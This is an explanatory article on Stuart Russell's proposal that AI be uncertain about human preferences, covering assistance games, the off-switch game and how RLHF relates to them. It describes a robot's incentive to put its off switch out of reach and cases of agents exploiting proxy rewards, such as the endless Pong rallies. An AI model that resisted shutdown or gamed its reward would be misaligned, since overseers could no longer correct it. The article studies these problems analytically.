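# What became of the proposal to make AI uncertain about its objective, in the era of RLHF and language models

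## The proposal and how language models are trained

Objective uncertainty, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a machine's explicit uncertainty about the human preferences it should serve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, has argued since 2016 that designers should build this uncertainty into AI systems. He argues that a machine should serve people with only partial information about their preferences, and learn more about those preferences as it works, rather than receive a fixed goal.

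Over the following decade, AI companies instead built their assistants by training large neural networks to continue human text, then adjusting them based on people's comparisons of their answers. Researchers disagree about how this affected Russell's proposal. Some think that training on human ratings put it into practice. Others think that such training brought back the fixed goal, that language models made the proposal unnecessary, or that it had never worked even in theory. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the two designs.

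### The standard model and the King Midas problem

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the prevailing approach to AI as the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner takes a destination and a cost function and returns the path that minimises the function. A reinforcement learning system takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of its behaviour. It then learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, aiming to collect the most reward over time. Other fields follow the same pattern, with control theorists minimising cost functions and economists maximising welfare.

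The approach works well where people can state the objective exactly, as in chess or Go. Elsewhere it runs into the King Midas problem, named after the king in Greek myth who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote and which first stated his proposal formally, recalls the myth and adds a household example. If designers reward a vacuum-cleaning robot each time it cleans up dirt, it earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Self-driving cars have shown milder forms of the problem. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she had often sat behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Its programmers had specified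 collision avoidance but not the rest of what people want from a car.

A misstated objective does limited harm while people can notice the error and step in. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, stated this condition in 1960, when he warned about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Russell worries that capable machines will prevent people from interfering. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to put its off switch out of reach, even without a survival instinct. Russell concludes that the standard model, for all its achievements, is a mistake. It takes a definition of intelligence that is reasonable for humans, who have their own objectives, and applies it to machines, whose objectives someone must write down completely and correctly. He keeps the standard model as a special case for tasks narrow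 enough that someone can specify the objective this way.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) replaces it with three principles. As Quanta Magazine reports them, the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences"; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell defines both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences are technically rankings of lotteries over complete futures, so they cover everything a person cares about. Behaviour includes choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, along with the artefacts and social structures that people have made. In a lecture partly transcribed in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell added humanity's whole written record, since so much of it describes people doing things and other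 people objecting. The text used to train language models therefore counts as evidence of preferences under the third principle.

### The assistance game

The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first published as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), expresses the principles mathematically. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a program estimates from a person's behaviour which reward function the person is maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in relying on it. First, a robot that adopted the estimated reward function as its own would want coffee itself whenever its owner wanted coffee. Second, a robot that only watches learns poorly, because a person who makes coffee efficiently has no reason to stop and show where the spare supplies are.

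An assistance game has two players, a human (H) and a robot or assistant (R). Its parts are:

- a set of states of the world, $\mathcal{S}$;
- two sets of actions, $\mathcal{A}^H$ for the human and $\mathcal{A}^R$ for the robot;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which give the chance of each next state once both players have acted;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, where each $\theta$ encodes one thing that the human might want;
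- a single reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, known to both players, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Play begins with a random draw of a state and a $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions, collect the shared reward and observe what the other did. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can use $\theta$, while the robot's policy $\pi_R$ has only the history of play to go on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the joint expected return, which depends on both policies, as

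$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$. This reward is a function $R$ of the state, the two actions and $\theta$.

The robot's payoff thus depends on $\theta$, which it cannot observe. It starts from the known distribution over $\theta$ and revises that distribution as the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally using only this belief and the current state. Large assistance games are hard to solve, but small ones can be solved exactly, and one of their examples shows the effect of the shared reward.

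A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected people to act this way would infer only that $\theta$ is below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the person is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains about 4 in the second. The person teaches and the robot learns because both do better that way, even though neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

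In the second round of this example, the robot can receive no further evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its best policy is then the one that would be best if $\theta$ were known to equal the mean of its belief. If the robot had concluded that $\theta$ was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it would behave exactly like a standard-model robot with $\theta$ fixed at 1/6. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty changes what a machine does only when more evidence about people's preferences can still arrive; otherwise, it averages out into one definite objective. He therefore locates the main difference between his model and the standard one in the flow of preference information at "run-time", while the machine is operating.

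### The off-switch game

The best-known result in this line of work concerns Wiener's condition. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with one available action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot moves first. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

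Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If the action is worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deference means leaving the decision to the human, including the decision to switch the machine off. It wins here because the human blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Write $U$ for the unknown value of the action. Acting or switching off, whichever looks better, yields $\max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$. Deferring to a human who chooses correctly yields $\mathbb{E}[\max\{U, 0\}]$, which is never smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference $\Delta$, the robot's incentive to defer,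 and show that

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

In the example, the two terms are 6, the gain from deferring instead of switching off, and 4, the gain from deferring instead of acting. The incentive to defer is the smaller of the two, 4, because the robot compares deferring with its next best option. The incentive is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. The same reasoning is behind a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information before a choice never lowers the expected value of choosing.

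Quanta Magazine gives an everyday example in which a robot is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel room. The room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first has an expected value of +18.

The result holds only if the human's choice depends on the value of the action. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2. A human who makes the wrong call with probability $e$ lowers the value of deferring from 6 to $6 - 10e$, so once $e$ passes 0.4 the robot does better to act alone. The robot must also be uncertain, and its incentive to defer fades as its uncertainty shrinks, which critics regard as the proposal's central weakness. Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found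 that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants defers readily and accomplishes little.

### Four commitments

The proposal makes four commitments, and one can check any later system against them.

1. The objective is the human's. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants, and the robot's payoff is the human's payoff. A machine that picks up a human desire and pursues it on its own behalf, like the robot that wants coffee, fails this test however accurately it has copied the desire.

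2. The machine represents its uncertainty. A robot in an assistance game carries a probability distribution over $\theta$, and the spread of that distribution affects its choices as well as the centre. A single best estimate of what people want, even a very good one, does not meet this commitment.

3. The machine keeps learning from people while it acts. If preference information stops flowing at deployment, the robot acts on an average objective from then on. In the lecture transcribed by New Savanna, Russell objected to the word "alignment" on these grounds, since it suggests that engineers align the machine once and then let it go. He expects machines always to lack information about large areas of human preference, partly because there are situations in which nobody has ever had to choose.

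4. Deference follows from the uncertainty. Nobody gives the robot in the off-switch game a rule about obeying the switch. It waits because waiting has the highest expected value. A machine that engineers had trained to halt on command would halt too, but the theorem would offer no assurance about it in situations outside its training.

Designers can decide whose objective a machine serves, how it represents uncertainty and when it learns. Deference follows mathematically from those decisions, but only under the further assumption that people choose well. A system can therefore meet some of the commitments and miss others. For example, one that learns a distribution over preferences from recorded behaviour and then stops learning is still uncertain, but its uncertainty loses most of its effect.

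### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a network that predicts text. In pretraining, engineers feed it text from the web on a very large scale, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters so that it gives a high probability to whichever token actually came next. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model $\pi$, training minimises

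$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what the writer wrote, and it does not measure whether the text is true, useful or kind. At this stage, the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example: after the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may ask the same question about Germany and Italy, extending what looks like a list.

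Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The loss is the same, but the data are prompts with good answers, and engineers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write only the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors, for this step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's immediate predecessor to ChatGPT.

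Both stages are imitation training, which pushes the model towards reproducing what a person wrote in the same context. The model may now imitate people less directly, since Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets have overtaken human-written ones for most fine-tuning. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models.

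### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of the difficulty of specifying a goal, which Russell would recognise. Lambert describes RLHF as a method for problems in which nobody can write the goal down. Engineers fit a reward function to human judgements instead of specifying one.

Christiano and colleagues worked out the modern form of this idea on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip with the better behaviour. The researchers treated reward as a hidden factor that explains those choices, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

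For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which the contractors ranked. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. On data from about 33,000 prompts the team then trained a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

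$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88 per cent. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the pairwise-comparison loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

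where $y_w$ is now the answer that the contractor preferred. A pair on which the reward model favours the preferred answer by 2 points adds 0.13 to the loss, and a pair on which it favours the other answer by 2 points adds 2.13. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

People sometimes disagree about such comparisons, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on the other contractors' choices, the models predicted correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

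In the last stage the reward model stands in for the people. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

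Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, produced by supervised fine-tuning. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. For a single answer the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, so an answer that has become twenty times as likely loses about $3\beta$ from its score. Engineers add the penalty because the reward model is a proxy. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and a policy that optimises its score without the penalty tends to produce text that scores well but that people would not choose.

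Each episode of this training consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast RLHF, where the human gives feedback from outside the environment, with an assistance game, where the human is a second player inside it, acting alongside the assistant towards a shared goal.

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of the plain GPT-3 model of equal size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. The contractors were not the users, so they had to infer from each prompt what its author had wanted.

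Developers have since changed how they train language models. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human comparisons with a reward for correct answers where answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its long written reasoning, was trained this way at large scale, then went through a final round that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. According to Lambert, by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then merging their skills into a single model. RLHF remains one of several training stages. Lambert credits it mainly with teaching models style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

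## The case that reward modelling put the proposal into practice

Researchers who see RLHF as a continuation of Russell's proposal point out that in both RLHF and the assistance game, nobody writes the objective down. People have preferences that the machine cannot observe, and their behaviour is the evidence for those preferences. Christiano and colleagues drew the connection in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, writing that their method could be seen as a "specific instance" of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences. They also cited Russell's warnings about misaligned objectives when they explained why the problem mattered.

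### The comparison loss as inference

The mathematics of reward modelling supports this reading. Suppose that a person has a hidden reward function $r$ that scores every answer, and that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how the person chooses between answers. If the person makes $n$ independent choices, preferring $y_w^i$ to $y_l^i$ in the $i$-th, the probability of the whole record is the product

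$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x^i, y_w^i) - r(x^i, y_l^i)\big).$$

Maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, picks the $r$ that makes the record most probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Dividing by $n$ then gives exactly the pairwise-comparison loss that engineers minimise when they train a reward model. Training a reward model therefore estimates a hidden reward function from people's choices, provided that people choose roughly as the model assumes. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly presents RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

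An assistance-game robot would keep the full distribution over $r$, which Bayes's rule gives from the same quantities. The probability of $r$ given the choices is proportional to $L(r)$ times its prior probability.

Suppose four people with the same preferences compare answers A and B, and three pick A. Before the comparisons, there were only three possibilities, all equally likely: A is better by 2 points, the answers are equally good, or B is better by 2 points. Bayes's rule now gives them probabilities of 56, 43 and 1 per cent. Maximum likelihood selects the first and drops the 43 per cent chance of a tie. If 400 people split in the same proportion, Bayes's rule puts almost all the probability on A being better by 2 points, so the two methods nearly agree. The single estimate is thus a good substitute for the distribution only when comparisons are plentiful.

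*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) disputes the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, describing RLHF as "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense". On this account, inverse reinforcement learning explains observed behaviour, whereas RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements and then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The two kinds of data do differ, because a rater gives a verdict on request, while a person making coffee is pursuing a goal. But Russell counts choices and requests as behaviour, so a rater's verdict is evidence under his third principle.

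The Bradley-Terry model also limits what a reward model can learn. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry can represent only preferences that fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The assistance game has the same limitation because it gives the human a single reward function, so this problem does not distinguish RLHF from Russell's proposal.

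### Comparisons as one kind of evidence among many

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the inference reading its most general form. Dragan had also co-written the papers that introduced the assistance game and the off-switch game. Their idea is that very different kinds of human behaviour are all choices from a set of options, and that people tend to choose options that lead to higher reward. To interpret a piece of behaviour, a robot needs to know the options the person had and the robot behaviour that each option corresponds to. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that goes with option $c$, the probability that the person chooses $c^*$ is

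$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\kappa$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options and $\kappa = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

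| Human behaviour | What the person chose from | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | The two clips | The chosen clip has the higher reward |
| Demonstrating a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration beats the alternatives |
| Pushing a robot arm aside | Every push the person could have given | The corrected path beats the paths that other pushes would have produced |
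| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping beats what the robot was about to do |

Jeon and colleagues use the same scheme to treat written instructions as evidence of what people want, along with the state of a room before the robot arrives. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that people have been avoiding it. A reward function written by a designer is also evidence, because the designer chose it from many possible ones after seeing how the robot behaved in training. The robot can then allow for the possibility that the designer overlooked something, which is how Russell wants a machine to treat a stated goal.

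Every kind of behaviour is evidence about the same hidden reward, so a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, when it had little information about the reward, and that comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. Developers of language models collect data in the same order, although supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the demonstrations and does not infer a reward from them.

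Jeon and colleagues state the update as Bayes's rule over reward functions. They add that this calculation is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or compute only the maximum-likelihood estimate, as they say Christiano and colleagues did in their 2017 paper. In this framework, RLHF approximates the inference that an assistance game requires, using one kind of evidence. Jeon and colleagues hoped for agents that "maintain uncertainty over what their reward should be" and keep refining their estimates. They also warned that a robot with a wrong model of human choice could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

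### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The 2017 system was closer to an assistance game than the usual summary of RLHF suggests. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. To choose which clips to show people, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most, using disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty about the reward. They called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They wrote that a system would ideally ask the question whose answer had the highest expected value, which is also how an assistance-game robot would decide what to ask.

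The method needed few comparisons. With 700 human comparisons per task, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward function, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour they did not know how to specify by hand.

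Christiano and colleagues also concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned behavior that did well by the predictor but badly by the true reward. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. This result supports Russell's emphasis on a continuing flow of information about preferences, though only during training and not after deployment.

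*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research agenda at DeepMind. It separated learning what to achieve, which is done by training the reward model, from learning how to achieve it. The agenda assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For results too complex for a person to judge unaided, the paper proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next agent. Someone judging a machine-written fantasy novel, for example, could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the characters' development. Leike and colleagues stressed that success was not guaranteed, and they left open whose preferences a machine should serve.

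Leike and colleagues described the assistance game as a formal model of reward modelling, and took from it the idea of optimising a hidden reward and the importance of communicating intentions efficiently. They had two objections to using it directly. First, designers would have to specify a good starting distribution over reward functions, which replaces one hard specification problem with another. Second, the game assumes that people can observe their own reward function, but they argued that people who could do this could give the function to the machine. In reward modelling, people need only recognise a better result when they see one.

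InstructGPT brought the agenda to language models. Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, took their aim of making a model act in accordance with the user's intentions from the 2018 paper. Training on human comparisons improved the model beyond what demonstrations had achieved. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning about 73 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions 71 per cent of the time. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, showed similar preferences. The last stage of training used less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

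InstructGPT also generalised beyond its training examples. More than 96 per cent of the prompts in the dataset were in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. These results support the assumption that a machine can learn intentions from data, within limits. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It had learned to put helpfulness to the user first, as the contractors did during training.

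### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, evaluate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system to take actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down a human utility function. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He believed that showing it worked would let researchers study its deeper problems and would provide components for more ambitious methods, such as recursive reward modelling and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

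He did not claim that RLHF solved alignment. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. He also denied that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment. His defence depends on people judging what a system does, and the system's uncertainty about its objective plays no part in it.

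Critics argued that RLHF had sped up dangerous development by making AI more profitable. They also argued that it hid problems by training models to avoid behaviour that looked bad. Christiano replied that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that researchers could still study models trained without it. He also thought imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. When a commenter credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success, he answered that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

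That answer weakens one argument for continuity. If imitation alone could have produced a similar assistant, ChatGPT's success is little evidence that inferring a hidden reward is what makes assistants useful. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart 73 per cent of the time, which shows that reward modelling improved the answers in their judgement, but not how much the improvement mattered to the public.

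### RLHF and the four commitments

Of the proposal's commitments, RLHF has the strongest claim to meeting the one that the AI's objective be the human's. The reward model estimates how good an answer is for the person who asked. A rater who prefers a good coffee recipe teaches the model to write good recipes, without implying that it should want coffee. But the estimate depends on the contractors' judgement and the company's instructions, which partly stand in for the judgement of the person who asked.

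To argue that reward modelling represents uncertainty, a defender can point to the three predictors of 2017 and the derivation from Bayes's rule. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) continues this line of work. InstructGPT is a harder case, because it used a single reward model. That model produces probabilities, but an 88 per cent chance that a rater will prefer one answer describes how much raters' choices vary, not how uncertain the scores themselves are. Hedging in InstructGPT's answers doesn't count either, because it expresses doubt about the world rather than about what the user wants. One answer, for example, stated that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from telling contractors to reward humility.

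Whether RLHF keeps learning from people depends on whether the machine is a single model or the whole series of models. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can indefinitely collect comparisons on the newest model and use them to train the next one. Many of their prompts came from customers using earlier versions. A defender can therefore treat the series as one system that learns from people as they use it. However, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

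Defenders have to rely most on plans when they argue that reward modelling put deference into practice. Leike and colleagues proposed that an agent could defer to a human when its reward estimates were very uncertain, which is close to Russell's reasoning. They also hoped that an accurate reward model would penalise resistance to the off switch along with other unwanted behaviour. An agent with such a reward model would accept being switched off because it had learned that people dislike resistance, even if it had no uncertainty about its objective. InstructGPT's training used neither mechanism, because each episode ended after one answer and the model never had to choose between acting and waiting for a person to decide.

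## The case that reward modelling brought back the fixed objective

In RLHF, engineers stop changing the reward model before the language model starts to optimise its score, so learning what people want is separate from acting on it. Researchers who see RLHF as a departure from Russell's proposal argue that the frozen reward model does the same job as the hand-written reward function in the standard model, because the machine still optimises an objective that it takes as given, even though that objective is now learned from human ratings. They also argue that RLHF optimises for the wrong thing, because raters reward answers that look good to them, even when those answers may not serve their interests.

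### Learning first and acting second

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who did his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, set out the general argument with colleagues in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). He explained it on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, by comparing two designs. In reward learning, one module infers what people want and passes a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, to a second module, which acts to maximise it. In assistance, a single module does both jobs, as the robot in an assistance game does, and it can act to learn about $\theta$ in order to earn more reward later.

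In Shah's main example, Alice wants a robot to bake her a pie, but she is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A reward-learning robot cannot form this plan because it has to finish learning before it acts, so if it starts baking now, it has to guess the filling.

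Shah gave two more advantages of combining the modules. First, the assistive robot can tell which questions are worth asking. A household robot that had to learn all of $\theta$ in advance might ask its owner when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed. The answers are all part of her reward function, but only a robot that considers what it is likely to do can tell that the last question can wait. Second, the assistive robot can learn from what people do around it. If it notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie while it loads the dishwasher, it may fetch the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot could learn from watching the same person bake, but it could help only the next time.

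According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the action. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, also describes RLHF as a special case of assistance problems. Critics can accept this classification; they object that the special case leaves out the behaviour that made the assistance game attractive.

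### Why the uncertainty stops mattering

A reward-learning system can be very uncertain about what people want and still act as if it were sure. Suppose that when learning ends, it gives each reward parameter $\theta$ the probability $b(\theta)$. It then chooses a policy $\pi$, which produces each possible course of events $\tau$ with probability $P^\pi(\tau)$. Write $G_\theta(\tau)$ for the total reward of $\tau$ if $\theta$ is the true parameter. The expected total is

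$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\, G_\theta(\tau) \;=\; \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau) \Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, G_\theta(\tau)\Big].$$

The sum in square brackets is the total reward of $\tau$ under the mean reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The best policy therefore depends only on that mean, as it did for the paperclip robot in its last round.

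We can swap the sums only because $P^\pi(\tau)$ does not depend on $\theta$. Once a person who knows $\theta$ takes part in the events, what she says and does depends on what she wants, so the probability becomes $P^\pi(\tau \mid \theta)$. The average then no longer reduces to a single reward function, and the machine can do better by making its later actions depend on her answers.

The same result applies to RLHF, whose objective is the average reward-model score minus a penalty that does not involve the reward model. Averaging the scores of a hundred reward models instead of using one would still give the language model one fixed function to maximise. The same was true of the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 on the average of three predictors.

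Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter, with a 0.6 chance of wanting a formal one and a 0.4 chance of wanting a casual one. A letter is worth 1 in the right style and 0 in the wrong style. The assistant could also write in a neutral style, worth 0.5 to either kind of user, or ask first, which subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and effort.

| Assistant's choice | User wants formal (0.6) | User wants casual (0.4) | Expected value |
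|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formal letter | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Write a casual letter | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Write a neutral letter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then write | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the assistant cannot ask, it should write the formal letter, as it would if it knew that a formal letter was worth 0.6 and a casual one 0.4. Shah mentioned one exception. A designer can make the system cautious by having it maximise the worst-case reward, or the reward at the fifth percentile, instead of the average. A system that maximised the worst case would write the neutral letter. Its uncertainty would affect its behaviour, but only by making it hedge, and the user would still get 0.5 instead of 0.9.

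RLHF lets a language model reply with a question, so the model could in principle learn to ask. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the conversations raters compare differ only in the assistant's last message. A rater who judges only that message sees a letter with a good chance of being right and a question that has not yet produced anything. The question's value of 0.9 comes from what happens next, which the rater never sees. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training on single replies discourages models from asking for clarification or hedging.

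Reward modelling can also make a model almost always follow the preference of a modest majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the formal letter. The Bradley-Terry model then gives it a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. If the starting model writes each style half the time and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective writes the formal letter 98 per cent of the time. The trained model almost always behaves as if all users wanted the same thing, even though the evidence showed that they were divided.

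A company could tell raters to give credit for good questions, and the model would then learn to ask in situations like those where raters had approved of asking. But the raters would have to work out when asking is worthwhile. If 95 per cent of users wanted formal letters, guessing would be worth 0.95 and asking would still be worth 0.9, so the assistant should write a formal letter without asking. An assistance-game robot calculates when to ask from the probabilities and the penalty for asking, whereas a model trained with RLHF has to learn this from the raters' examples.

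Defenders can also point out that the reward model is a fixed function but not a fixed goal, because it takes the conversation as input. If a user says a letter is too stiff, a good reward model scores casual letters higher, and the language model learns to change style. The assistant therefore still gets information about the user's preferences while it is in use. A narrower weakness remains, because training on single replies teaches the model to use corrections that people volunteer but doesn't reward it for eliciting them.

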